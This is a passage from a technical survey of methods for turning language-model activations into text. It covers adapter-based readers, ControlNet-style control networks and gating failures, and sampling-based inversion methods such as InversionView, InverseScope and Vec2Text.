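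The Q-Former has the lowest loss, 0.035 below the best MLP (a perplexity of about 5.15 versus 5.33). This gap is much larger than the variation between training runs. Five runs of stage 2 on about half the data, with different random seeds, had a standard deviation of 0.0012. However, the two designs also had different learning rates, and the researchers put more trust in comparisons within one type of adapter. A builder can reasonably choose the Q-Former because it is smaller, but the evidence that it reads activations better is only suggestive.

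### Reading another model's activations

In the previous section's ROUGE-L comparison on Qwen3-4B activations, LatentQA scored 0.235 and the Activation Oracle scored 0.198. The adapter-based reader from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* scored 0.254 with Qwen3-4B as its generator. Its standard deviation across questions was about 0.25, as large as its average score, because a reader may get one short answer exactly right and the next completely wrong.

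Comparing the readers question by question removes much of this variation. The adapter-based reader scored an average of 0.019 higher than LatentQA (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.028) and had the higher score on 54% of questions. It scored an average of 0.056 higher than the Activation Oracle (0.045 to 0.066). On Llama-3.1-8B activations, with each method using Llama as its generator, the adapter-based reader and LatentQA scored nearly the same, at 0.286 and 0.285.

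In the results above, the generator is the same model that produced the activations. When Qwen3-4B read the Llama activations through the adapter instead, the score fell slightly, to 0.274. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, found a larger loss in a follow-up paper, *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They retrained all the readers on new data and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. On Llama activations, the adapter-based reader scored 0.492 with Llama as the generator but 0.439 with Qwen3-4B, below LatentQA's 0.475. On activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the Qwen3-4B reader scored 0.433, compared with 0.496 for the Activation Oracle and 0.516 for LatentQA.

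The Mistral result mixes the effect of changing models with the effect of generator size, because the generators in the other two readers were six times larger. Further training against false statements later raised a Qwen3-4B reader above all of these scores, so the loss from changing models isn't fixed.

The advantage of cross-model reading is reuse. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests whether a generator trained to answer questions about one model's activations can be reused for another model. The researchers freeze the generator and its LoRA, and train only a new adapter. With a LoRA trained on Qwen activations, the generator scored 0.257 on Llama activations, compared with 0.274 when they trained both the adapter and the LoRA for Llama. In the other direction, the transferred generator scored 0.260, slightly above the 0.254 of the fully trained one. That gain is doubtful, because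 the fully trained generator seems to come from an older recipe with a smaller LoRA. Transfer works fairly well, but each new source model and each new layer still needs its own adapter of about 240 million parameters.

A smaller generator also takes fewer GPU-hours to train. For a source model with 12 billion parameters, a reader built from a copy of the model took 7.1 GPU-hours per pass through the data in stage 1 and 26.5 in stage 2. With a generator of 4 billion parameters, these fell to 2.7 and 11.6, while the validation loss rose from 1.6004 to 1.6594. The researchers attribute the reduction in GPU-hours to storing the activations in advance, which means the source model needn't stay in memory. But a reader built from a copy could use stored activations too, so most of the reduction probably comes from the generator's size.

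### What the adapter adds and what the generator adds

A correct answer can come from the activation, from habits the generator learned in stage 2, or from its general knowledge. To separate these sources, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested the reader with parts removed or replaced. The plain generator, without an activation, did poorly. Soft tokens from a random adapter didn't help, and the adapter from stage 1 helped a little. The LoRA without soft tokens did much better on classification-style questions, such as those about the tone of a tweet, but remained weak on facts and on summarising the text, where only the complete reader did well.

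Classification-style questions are therefore a poor test of whether a reader uses the activation. The comparison on Qwen activations is consistent with this. The adapter-based reader, the Activation Oracle and LatentQA scored similarly on classification (0.272, 0.270 and 0.264) but differed much more on fact questions (0.233, 0.129 and 0.200), which a generator can't answer from learned response patterns alone.

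The generator also needs to learn how to use the information the adapter passes to it. A reader that completed stage 1 and then a stage 2 without factual questions scored 0.143 on facts by BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Further training on facts raised this to 0.366, but the score on other questions fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on both kinds of question together gave 0.361 on facts and 0.314 on the others.

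A strong generator can fail by filling the gaps in a weak signal with something plausible. One source text reported that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon. The reader's answer was that Lebanese security forces were moving into a refugee camp to prevent an influx of Palestinians. Only Lebanon and the security forces were right, and the rest was made up. In a sample of 50 factual questions, two language models rated 64% and 70% of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 30% and 24% at least partly right about the details.

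The problem gets worse on unfamiliar material. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* tests readers on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each containing a name. The adapter-based reader gave the right name 8% of the time and made one up 87% of the time, and the Activation Oracle and LatentQA did no better. A reader with the same type of adapter, trained only to reproduce text, never gave the right name but made one up only 6% of the time. This suggests that the made-up names come mostly from training the generator to answer every question rather than from the adapter.

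With Llama activations, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports ROUGE-L scores that rise steadily from 0.239 to 0.296 as the Qwen generator grows from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In *Rep2Text*, where the task is only to recover the input text, a Llama generator with 3 billion parameters recovered as many of the input words from a Mistral activation as a Qwen generator with 72 billion. These results also hint that larger generators are better at answering questions than at reading vectors, but the comparison is loose because the two papers use different adapters.

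Neither training stage requires the adapter to preserve conclusions the source model has reached that aren't in the text. Stage 1 rewards the adapter for reproducing the input. In the carrot example, the correct output at the line break would be the request for a couplet and its first line. "Rabbit" is not in that text, so the adapter could discard a planned rhyme without increasing the loss. Stage 2 doesn't correct this, because its questions are also about the source text. The adapter may still carry the source model's conclusions, since nothing forces it to drop them, but no experiment in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests for this. The paper describes the output as a readout of recoverable information, not a causal explanation.

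### A reader for an image generator

A diffusion model, a completely different kind of source model, is a better test of this because its result is a visible image. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions about the finished image from activations partway through the process. Their source model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, takes 28 steps, and they read its activations at steps 6, 13 and 21.

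Here the activation is a whole grid of vectors, 1,024 of them with 1,536 numbers each, one for every patch of the image. The adapter treats them as a 32 × 32 picture and shrinks it with convolutions, which use the same small set of weights everywhere on the grid:

1,024 × 1,536 → 32 × 32 × 768 → 16 × 16 × 768 → 8 × 8 × 768 → 64 × 4,096

The last step turns each of the 64 remaining positions into a vector of Llama's width. These vectors are rescaled to the length of the 64 placeholder embeddings, which they then replace. Because the adapter shares weights, it has only 29.6 million parameters.

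The researchers freeze the LoRA for the first 1,000 training steps instead of adding a separate stage in which the adapter learns to reproduce text. A randomly initialized adapter produces only noise at first, and a LoRA trained alongside it could learn to ignore the placeholders.

Half of the test questions are about details in the prompt, and half are about details the prompt left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", an open question might be what colour the letter is, which the image model made dark green. At step 6, the reader answered 66.6% of the open questions correctly, compared with 35.9% without an activation and 37.5% with one from another image, so slightly more than a third of the answers can be guessed. A vision-language model given the unfinished image decoded at the same step scored 43.5%. On questions about the prompt, the reader scored 55.3%, compared with 12.2% without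 an activation.

The activation also contains information about the prompt, so the reader might be inferring the rest from that. To check this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the full prompt to a language model, and gave the prompt and the unfinished image to a vision-language model. Both did worse than the reader on the open questions. But only the reader had trained on 1.5 million answers about this image model's pictures, so part of its advantage may be familiarity with what the model usually draws. Training the prompt-only model on the same answers would show whether it is.

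A steering experiment gives stronger evidence that the reader relies on more than guesses about typical images, since such guesses would give no useful direction for changing a particular image. The researchers fine-tuned the image model so that the reader would give a chosen answer, such as "pencil" when asked about the medium, and then checked the finished images. With the smallest permitted change to the image, 40.6% had the intended attribute, compared with 16.8% for an existing steering method and 16.4% when a vision-language model replaced the reader.

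The adapter depended on the activations it was trained on. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate reader for each of the three steps, then tested each reader at other steps. Training each reader took about nine days on one GPU. Accuracy held up at neighbouring steps but fell at more distant ones.

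## Attaching a separate control network

A separate control network adds its signal to the generator's vectors at many layers, whereas direct insertion and learned adapters deliver the activation at a few positions in the prompt. The generator's weights stay frozen, so training can't damage its ability to write, and removing the control network restores the original model exactly.

### ControlNet

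The best-known design comes from image generation. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2023) describes a way to make Stable Diffusion follow a sketch, a depth map or a human pose as well as a text prompt. Many such tasks have fewer than 100,000 training examples, and retraining the whole model on so few could damage what it had learned from billions of images.

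Their solution, ControlNet, locks the weights of a block of the network, makes a trainable copy of the block, and gives the copy the extra condition. Let x be the block's input, c the condition, Θ the locked weights and Θ_c the copy's weights. The combined output is

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

where F is the block's computation. Z₁ and Z₂ are *zero convolutions*, which are linear maps that act on each image position separately and whose weights and biases all start at zero. Before training, Z₁(c) is zero, so the copy receives the same input as the original, and Z₂ multiplies the copy's output by zero. That leaves y_c = F(x; Θ), the original model's output.

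Zhang and Agrawala copy Stable Diffusion's 12 encoder blocks and its middle block, and add the copies' outputs to the connections that lead into the decoder. Gradients don't have to pass through the locked encoder, so each training step takes only about 34% more time and 23% more GPU memory. They trained a depth-controlled version in five days on one consumer GPU with 200,000 examples. Twelve people tried to distinguish its images from those of an industrial model trained on more than 12 million examples, and did little better than chance (precision 0.52).

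The copy has to be a strong network when the prompt is uninformative. When a single convolution replaced each copied block, the model still followed a sketch if the prompt described the scene, but failed if the prompt was empty or vague. Replacing the zero convolutions with randomly initialized ones hurt performance about as much, which suggests that noise from the new connections damaged the copy early in training. An activation reader resembles the empty-prompt case, because its instruction contains nothing about the source text. A very small control branch may therefore also be too weak for an activation reader, although this is an inference from results on images.

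For a language model, Z₁ and Z₂ would be linear maps applied at each token position, and F would be a transformer layer. Training would take more computation because a language model has no separate encoder whose gradients can be skipped. If the signal enters at an early layer, gradients must be computed through almost the whole frozen network. Copying half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B would also mean training about 3.5 billion parameters, compared with 241 million for the adapter in the previous section.

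It is uncertain whether anyone has published a full ControlNet-style reader of language-model activations. The evidence on how one would behave comes from related systems and from algebra that holds for any network.

### Why a connection that starts at zero can learn

A connection whose weights are all zero might seem likely to stay that way. Let u be the vector that enters the connection, and let its output be

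o_i = b_i + Σⱼ W_ij uⱼ

Write δ_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to o_i. The other gradients are then

gradient of W_ij = δ_i uⱼ

gradient of b_i = δ_i

gradient of uⱼ = Σ_i W_ij δ_i

The first of these gradients doesn't depend on W, so the weights change on the first update if neither u nor δ is zero. The last gradient, which reaches the branch behind the connection, is zero while W is zero. The branch therefore starts learning one update after the connection does.

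Suppose a branch computes u = v·c, where c = 2 and v starts at 0.5, and the connection multiplies u by w, which starts at 0. The target output is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first update, the gradient of w is −1 and the gradient of v is 0, so w rises to 0.1 and v stays at 0.5. The output is now 0.1. On the second update, the gradient of v is −0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.18, so v rises to 0.518.

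If v had also started at zero, u would have been zero, making the gradient of w zero. The gradient of v would also have been zero because w was zero, so neither v nor w would ever change. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) calls this a gradient deadlock and avoids it by giving one of the two matrices small random starting values. LoRA avoids it in the same way, since only B starts at zero. Biases don't solve the problem, because although the last one in the chain would change, it would add the same constant whatever the activation was.

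ControlNet can train with two zero connections on one path because x is added between them. The copy's output is therefore nonzero even when Z₁(c) is zero, so Z₂ changes on the first update. Gradients reach Z₁ on the second, and only then does the condition start to affect the output. Training could fail if the copy received only Z₁(c), without x. A Llama-style layer has no biases and turns a zero input into a zero output, so Z₂ would receive only zeros and the network would never start training.

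### Gated cross-attention

A lighter design adds a cross-attention step to some of the generator's layers, in which the generator's vectors h attend to a set of outside vectors E. In a reader, these would be activations:

h′ = h + tanh(a) · Attention(h, E)

The gate a is a single learned number for each layer and starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the generator initially behaves as if the new step weren't there. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the gate's first gradient is

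gradient of a = Σ_t δ_t · Attention(h_t, E)

summed over token positions t. The attention weights have to start at random values. If a builder also set the attention step's output matrix to zero for safety, the result would be the deadlock described above.

Early in training, a scalar gate is at a disadvantage to a zero convolution because it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the output of the randomly initialised attention. The matrix in a zero convolution can turn the branch's output in a useful direction from the first update. If the attention's output lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others, their contributions to the gate's gradient largely cancel. A nearly closed gate also shrinks the gradients that train the attention step, although optimisers such as Adam partly compensate by rescaling each weight's updates.

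In *Zero-Gated Cross-Attention*, Basavaraj and Verma (2026) report using this formula in six layers of a frozen Falcon-40B model to feed in images, audio and video. Loss on held-out data was 4.35 without the new steps and 2.22 with them, at an average gate size of 0.07. This is weak evidence that the model used the signal, because the added network had about 40 billion trainable parameters, as many as the model itself, and could have lowered the loss by learning the style of the answers. There was no comparison with blank or mismatched inputs. The training loss fell to 0.0007, which points to heavy memorisation, and no log or checkpoint survives to reproduce the figures from. The reported average improvement (1.91) also doesn't match the difference between the two reported averages (2.09).

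### Attention to a single vector

Activation readers often have only one vector to work with. As explained earlier, its key k then gets a weight of 1 whatever the query q_t at position t, so every position receives the same vector, vW, where v is the activation and W combines the value and output matrices. Using several attention heads changes nothing, since the weight is 1 in each of them. The query and key matrices also get no gradient, because nothing they do can alter the weight. The gated step reduces to

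h_t′ = h_t + tanh(a) · vW

This is continuous steering with a learned linear map, so it may reduce fluency, as Macocco and colleagues found for steering. Making the same addition at every position can still convey information, because the frozen layers above respond to it differently at different positions. But the addition can't supply "carrot" while the generator describes the prompt and then "rabbit" when it describes the next line.

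Montero, Pappas and Smith (2021), in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*, ran into this problem with a system that compresses a sentence into one vector z and trains a one-layer decoder to rebuild the sentence from it. Their remedy is a gate that depends on the position:

g_t = σ(G q_t + G′ z)

o_t = g_t ⊙ (zW_V)

G and G′ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If zW_V is (4, −2), a gate of (0.9, 0.1) at one position gives (3.6, −0.2), and a gate of (0.1, 0.9) at the next gives (0.4, −1.8). The decoder can therefore use different parts of the same vector at different positions, though the gate can only shrink each number, not reverse its sign.

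There is little evidence that this gate helps. Montero and colleagues say only that it helped generation in preliminary experiments, and they trained their decoder, whereas a control network has to work with a frozen one.

Adding one learned "empty" key k₀ with a value of zero also restores selectivity, without expanding the activation into several vectors. The weight on the activation then becomes σ(q_t · (k − k₀) / √d), which can vary by position. A ControlNet-style copy doesn't need this fix, because it processes h_t together with the activation and its output varies with h_t.

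### An image generator that reads a vision model

The closest existing example is *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025), which visualises the activations of image classifiers by generating images, not text. A ControlNet feeds activations from the source model (ResNet50, ConvNeXt or SwinV2) into the generator, a frozen version of Stable Diffusion with a fixed, uninformative prompt.

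A classifier's last layers hold a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. For ResNet50, this is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A small network stretches the grid to 32 × 32 and reduces each vector to 320 numbers, the size the image generator uses internally. Training on ImageNet took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs. Each new classifier or layer needs its own ControlNet.

Neukirch and colleagues generated 10,000 images from the activations of existing photographs. They ran each image through the classifier to check whether its activations and top prediction matched the photograph's. For comparison, they averaged the grid into a single vector and gave the ControlNet a copy of that vector at every position.

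| Classifier | Activation similarity, full grid | Activation similarity, one vector | Same top prediction, full grid | Same top prediction, one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 81% | 23% |

Similarity here is the median cosine between matching cells of the two grids. It is low for the averaged vector, as expected, because one vector can't specify a whole grid. The low agreement on predictions is more informative. These classifiers average the grid before choosing a label, so the averaged vector contains everything that determines the prediction, yet the control network still failed to get the label right about four times in five. Most activation readers also work from single vectors, so copying one activation to every position of a control network could fail for them too. The result may not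 carry over directly, since a description doesn't need a layout as an image does.

The matching predictions with the full grid are weak evidence that the ControlNet conveys much more than the class label. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the image generator only the name of a class, the classifiers recognised that class in 68% to 72% of the images, so a system that passed on only the label could score nearly as well as the ControlNet. ResNet50's top predictions also matched more often on images made from SwinV2's activations (77%) than on images made from its own (63%). This suggests that the images mostly show what was in the photograph, which any good classifier can recognise, rather than how one particular classifier represents it.

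### Gates that stay shut

A control network that starts at zero may stay near zero. The gradient on a generator's output scores depends on its errors. If the generator already gives the correct next word a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that word's score has a size of 0.01, compared with 0.90 if the probability is 0.10. In a description of the carrot activation, a frozen generator can predict most of the connecting words from general knowledge of English. Only a few words, such as "carrot", produce large gradients on the gate, and these may not all move it in the same direction.

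Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues studied this failure in vision-language models, which answer questions about images (*The Gate Always Closes*, 2026). The extra signal was a graph of how regions of the image relate, such as which region lies inside another. They built five designs on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three adjusted the attention between parts of the image, and two added four soft tokens, called prefix tokens, after the image.

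Every design multiplied the signal by a learned gate, which started at 0.69 in the attention designs and at zero in the prefix designs. After training, Farazi and colleagues compared accuracy with the signal on and with it multiplied by zero, using 1,000 questions about relations.

| Design | Final multiplier | Effect of the signal on accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention adjustment | 0.40 | +0.5 points (−0.4 to +1.3) |
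| Attention adjustment, weaker geometric training | 0.44 | 0.0 (−0.6 to +0.5) |
| Attention adjustment, LoRA frozen, trained on caption pairs | 0.0002 | +0.2 (−0.3 to +0.8) |
| Prefix tokens, scaled to normal length | −0.36 | +0.1 (−1.1 to +1.3) |
| Prefix tokens, unscaled | +0.005 | −6.7 (−8.4 to −5.0) |

The title overstates the result for the gates, because gates with multipliers of 0.40 and −0.36 are not closed in any ordinary sense. The gates on the unscaled prefix did stay near zero, and did so again in all 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and all three on InternVL3-8B. The more useful finding for a builder is that a gate's value is a poor guide to its effect on the answers. A multiplier of −0.36 made almost no difference to these answers, while one of 0.005 made them much worse.

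The unscaled design behaves this way because the generator rescales each vector before its first attention step. For a prefix token t with a gate multiplier γ, the rescaled vector is

γt / √(γ²r² + ε)

where r is the root-mean-square size of t's entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With r = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a multiplier of 0.005 already gives the first attention step 85% of the full-strength vector. The problem arises when a gate scales everything in a slot. In gated cross-attention, the gated term joins a vector h that is already large, so the rescaling doesn't amplify it in this way.

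The same unscaled prefix raised accuracy by 1.5 points on a test of choosing the true caption from two. Farazi and colleagues explain that a distortion affects the scores of both captions and mostly cancels when the model compares them, but not when it writes an answer. A reader's text could get worse in the same way while its scores on a multiple-choice test improve.

### Attention to empty slots

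Farazi and colleagues found that the amount of attention an inserted vector's position receives doesn't show whether the generator uses the vector. In one scaled-prefix model, the four slots received 26% of the attention from the answer positions, about 40 times chance. When the slots held exact zeros, they still received 24%, about 38 times chance. With the signal at full strength, the share fell to 1.4%, about twice chance.

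The slots act as *attention sinks*, positions that collect attention regardless of what they hold. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. The slots received little attention in the first layer, when they contained zeros, and much more in the middle of the network, after earlier layers had written output into them.

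In most of the prefix models, keeping four slots filled with zeros lowered accuracy on relational questions by 2 to 5 points compared with removing the slots. Zeroing the slots and removing them are therefore different controls, and an evaluation of an activation reader needs both, along with tests that use activations from the wrong text.

### Would a reader's gate close?

Farazi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gate closes. One applies when the model is trained on pairs of captions and has to score the true caption above a false one. The signal depends only on the image, so it is the same for both captions and can separate them only through its interaction with their words. To test this, they measured the gate's gradient at zero on 120 caption pairs. The gradient of the difference between the two scores averaged 0.7 (standard error 3.5), which is indistinguishable from zero. The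 gradient of the ordinary next-word loss on one caption averaged −15.9 (standard error 6.6).

Activation readers usually train on the next-word loss, where this probe did find a gradient, so the first cause doesn't directly apply to them. The probe also used only one model, which had been trained with its prefix always on, so it can't establish why the gates in the other designs stayed low.

The second cause is that the signal doesn't lower the loss, or even raises it. This seems likely in the vision study, because the researchers computed the graph from an image that the model already received. By contrast, a reader's generator never receives the source text. It can get words such as "carrot" only from the activation, so opening the gate should lower the loss. ControlNet training creates a similar incentive to use the signal by replacing half of the text prompts with empty ones. But this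 reasoning is an inference, and it fails for questions that a generator can answer from learned patterns alone. A LoRA trained alongside the gate makes that easier, as it did for the classification-style questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

Farazi and colleagues do not expect closure when the signal's contribution depends on the text being processed. They conjecture that side networks whose contribution ignores the text are at risk of closure, but they haven't tested any. Cross-attention to a single activation would be an example, since it adds the same vector whatever the generator is writing. This risk is another reason to prefer a position-dependent gate or a ControlNet-style copy.

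Forcing a gate open doesn't reliably help. On Qwen2-VL-7B, setting a closed gate to 1.5 or 2.0 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In the two LLaVA models trained with a full-strength prefix and no gate, the prefix lowered relational accuracy by 7.4 and 15.5 points. Farazi and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to inject such a signal scale it to normal length, leave out the optional gate, and train on an objective that rewards using the signal.

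### Memory for a frozen model

Jeong's study attaches a memory to Flan-T5-XL, a completely frozen model with 3 billion parameters, so that the model can answer questions about earlier turns of a conversation that are no longer in its input. The memory is the model's only source of information about those turns. It consists of vectors from the model's own encoder, so it is quite close to a store of activations.

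Jeong compared six ways of attaching the memory and scored each by how far the memory closed the gap between perfect answers and the model's answers with the memory set to zero. The scores below are averages over five ranges of how long ago the model received the fact, at two memory sizes.

| Method | Small memory | Large memory |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens before the encoder | 0.02% | 9.86% |
| Cross-attention with a coefficient starting at zero | 11.91% | 10.69% |
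| Extra keys and values for the decoder | 0.00% | 12.05% |
| Associative matrix | 9.34% | 11.60% |
| Cross-attention with a content-dependent gate | 0.15% | 8.34% |
| Slots with selective writing | 10.47% | 10.99% |

The two kinds of cross-attention are the most useful comparison. Both start at or near zero and store information in the same way, but with the small memory the first scored 11.91% and the second 0.15%. Their memories were the same size, so size alone, to which Jeong attributes the failures, doesn't explain the difference. A gate that stayed shut would also explain the result. The second method uses a sigmoid gate that starts almost closed, and its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is only about 0.02 when g is 0.02. A plain coefficient that starts at exactly zero has no such factor.

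The scores should be read with caution because the formula counts any improvement from the memory but treats any harm as zero, so even random changes to the answers would produce a positive average. Each method was also trained only once. Both cross-attention designs include a separate memory step in every decoder layer, but Jeong's implementation reads the memory once and passes the result to the decoder as extra encoder positions. The comparison therefore can't show whether feeding a signal into many layers works better than feeding it in once, and that expected advantage is the main reason to build a separate control network.

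## Sampling texts and keeping those that reproduce the activation

The schemes in the last three sections accept whatever text the generator writes. Sampling with scoring adds an outer loop that runs each text through the source model and discards or revises it if the resulting activation is too far from the one under study. Nobody has to judge whether a text describes the activation accurately, because the texts are possible inputs, not descriptions.

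### What the nearby inputs have in common

Huang and colleagues define the content of an activation as whatever is common to all the inputs that lead to it. Suppose "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce nearly the same vector, while sentences about other people produce different ones. The vector then encodes that the subject is John, and nothing about leave or dogs. Let z be the activation under study, f(x) the activation that text x produces, and D a measure of distance. The set of equivalent inputs, which they call the ε-preimage, is

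B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

The threshold ε has to be greater than zero. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token vector in a standard transformer, and that exceptions need specially constructed weights. They also tested 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found no two with the same vector. At ε = 0, the only equivalent input would therefore be the original text, and every activation would appear to encode everything that came before it.

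An algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues can even recover that text quickly. It tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the source model's vector matches. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error in about 28 seconds each, though it needs the vectors from every position, not just the last. Since nearly everything about the input is recoverable in principle, it is more useful to ask which differences in the input move the activation far enough to make a meaningful difference in later layers, with the threshold setting how far is enough.

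### Five sentences and a threshold

In this hypothetical example, a generator produces five other lines for the activation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The distances are invented.

| Proposed line | Distance |
|---|---|
| She spied a carrot and ran to grab it, | 0.04 |
| He found a carrot and tried to nab it, | 0.07 |
| He saw a turnip and had to grab it, | 0.09 |
| Biting his nails was an awful habit, | 0.16 |
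| He saw a carrot and left it alone, | 0.38 |

With ε = 0.10, the first three lines remain. In all three, someone takes a vegetable and the line ends with a rhyme for "rabbit". The person and the exact vegetable vary, so the activation doesn't encode them strongly. The last line shares most of its words with the original, but its activation is the furthest from the original's.

Raising ε to 0.20 admits the line about nail-biting, so the reading no longer includes the vegetable, only the rhyme. The activation hasn't changed and still distinguishes vegetables from nails, but that difference falls within the looser threshold.

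Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model that adds three-digit numbers. For one activation in the sum 920 + 878, the reading at a tight threshold was that the hundreds digits were 9 and 8 and the tens digits were 2 and 7. At a looser threshold, the reading still included the hundreds digits but only the sum of the tens digits, 9. At the loosest, it included only the approximate sums. The readings didn't contradict each other.

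Looking only at the closest few texts can mislead. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, the nearest samples all began with 98, which suggested that the activation encoded the first two digits. But no two activations at that site were more than 0.0184 apart, so a threshold of 0.1 would accept every possible input. Replacing the activation with its average barely changed the model's answers, which indicates that the model wasn't using the digits even though they could be recovered from the activation.

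Changing the threshold cannot show whether the carrot activation encodes a planned "rabbit" or only the sound, because every line kept at 0.20 ends in that sound. A researcher could construct a counterexample, such as the same words in a prompt that asks for a news report, and measure its distance from the carrot activation. A small distance would count against a planned rhyme, but a large one would be harder to interpret because it might only reflect the change from verse to news.

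### InversionView

Trying every possible text is infeasible, so Huang and colleagues trained a generator to propose likely ones. In their smaller experiments, the generator is a two-layer transformer. They attach a learned code to the activation that marks its location in the source model, pass the result through six MLP layers, and then apply a separate linear map for each layer of the generator. They add the resulting vector to the sequence as one extra position. The generator's attention heads can divide their weight between this position and the words written so far, so the activation's influence can vary from word to word, unlike in cross-attention to a single vector.

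The generator trains on pairs of activations and the inputs that produced them, using the ordinary next-word loss. This rewards it for reproducing the original input, which is too narrow for exploring a neighbourhood. At sampling time the researchers therefore raise the temperature, which makes less likely words more common, and add random noise to the activation. They typically draw about 250 texts at each of several settings. The source model then processes every text, and the loop compares the activation at each position with the target and records the smallest distance. For most tasks, the distance is

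D = ‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖

with ε = 0.1. People then look through a mixture of texts from inside and outside the threshold. The rejected ones matter because a property that they share too may simply be common in the training data.

One case study used a two-layer model that counts characters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It was right 99.53% of the time. The researchers studied an input in which the letter after the bar was "g" and the count was 3.

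In the first layer, before the MLP, all the texts within the threshold were questions about "g", but some had a count of 4. After the MLP, only texts with a count of 3 remained, because the MLP had moved the activations for other counts further away. At the colon in the next layer, the count was still 3, but the letter could now be "c" or "m". The model had passed on the count and largely dropped the letter, which was no longer needed.

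This suggests that the first layer counts at the letter after the bar, and the second copies the result to the colon. To test this, Huang and colleagues changed one character before the bar and copied attention outputs from the run on the changed input into the original run. Replacing either the first layer's output at the letter or the second layer's output at the colon produced the whole change in the model's answer scores, and then replacing the other added nothing or almost nothing. This fits a count that travels along a single path. Further experiments showed that the model also uses cues about position, so this account is incomplete.

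On GPT-2 Small, the method's results matched those of earlier, much more laborious work for 23 of 26 attention heads involved in choosing a name. The researchers examined only a few heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the study, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### From a threshold to a distribution

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended the idea to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Instead of a sharp boundary, they can give each input a weight that falls with distance:

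P(x; z) ∝ k( D(f(x), z) / ε )

where k can be the Gaussian k(d) = exp(−d²). With ε = 0.1, the five lines above get weights of about 0.85, 0.61, 0.44, 0.08 and almost zero. Lines that end in a rhyme for "rabbit" then have nearly 100% of the total weight, lines with a vegetable 96%, and lines with a carrot 74%. The reading becomes a matter of degree. Luo and colleagues call a similar quantity, averaged over many activations, the feature consistency rate. It is the probability that a sampled text has the same value of a feature as the original input. A feature with only two values can match half the time by luck, so a rate needs comparing with the rate for unrelated inputs.

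They train the generator to sample from this distribution by adding noise to the activations. A noisy vector could have come from any input with a nearby activation, so the generator has to spread its probability over all those inputs. Without noise, it tended to memorise which text belonged to which vector. The generator also learns how common each text is in the training data, so common texts appear among the samples more often than their distances alone would predict.

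The generator itself is GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on typical inputs for the task and then frozen. Added control layers bring in the activation. At position i, where the generator's vector is hᵢ, a control layer adds

tanh(qᵢ · k) v

with qᵢ computed from hᵢ, and the key k and value v computed from the activation. This is a gate that depends on position, applied to a frozen generator. Unlike a softmax over a single key, the tanh can take any value between −1 and 1.

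On the same name-choosing task, the share of proposals that fell outside the threshold dropped from 10.2% with InversionView to 3.5%, averaged over 144 attention heads, and from 60.5% to 31.7% for the worst head. The method also helped explain an earlier finding about Gemma-2-2B. When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as translating into French, the model's activations in a narrow range of layers represent the task but not yet the answer. Luo and colleagues found that attention outputs carry the task from about layer 13, but the word to translate only from about layer 16. This fits the results of transplanting activations between prompts, where activations from the earlier layers transferred the task and those from the later layers transferred the specific answer.

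### Revising a text instead of discarding it

A rejected text is still useful, because the difference between its vector and the target shows what is wrong with it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to recover text from sentence embeddings, the single vectors that search systems store for whole passages. Its method, Vec2Text, starts with a guess. A second model then receives the guess, its vector, the target vector, and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better version. Vec2Text embeds the new version and repeats the process.

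In one example the target is a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess has him born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The second has the right year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity is 0.99. The third differs from the original by one comma, and the fourth is exact. The second guess suggests that the exact day and town barely affect the embedding, so inputs that differ only in those details are nearly equivalent.

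With 50 rounds and several candidates kept at each round, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. Feedback from the embeddings of its own guesses was essential. Without the search over several candidates, exact recovery rose from 1.5% to 52.0% in 50 rounds, but a version that never received this feedback reached only 4.2%. Passage length was the main limit. On embeddings from an OpenAI model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages of about 81 tokens.

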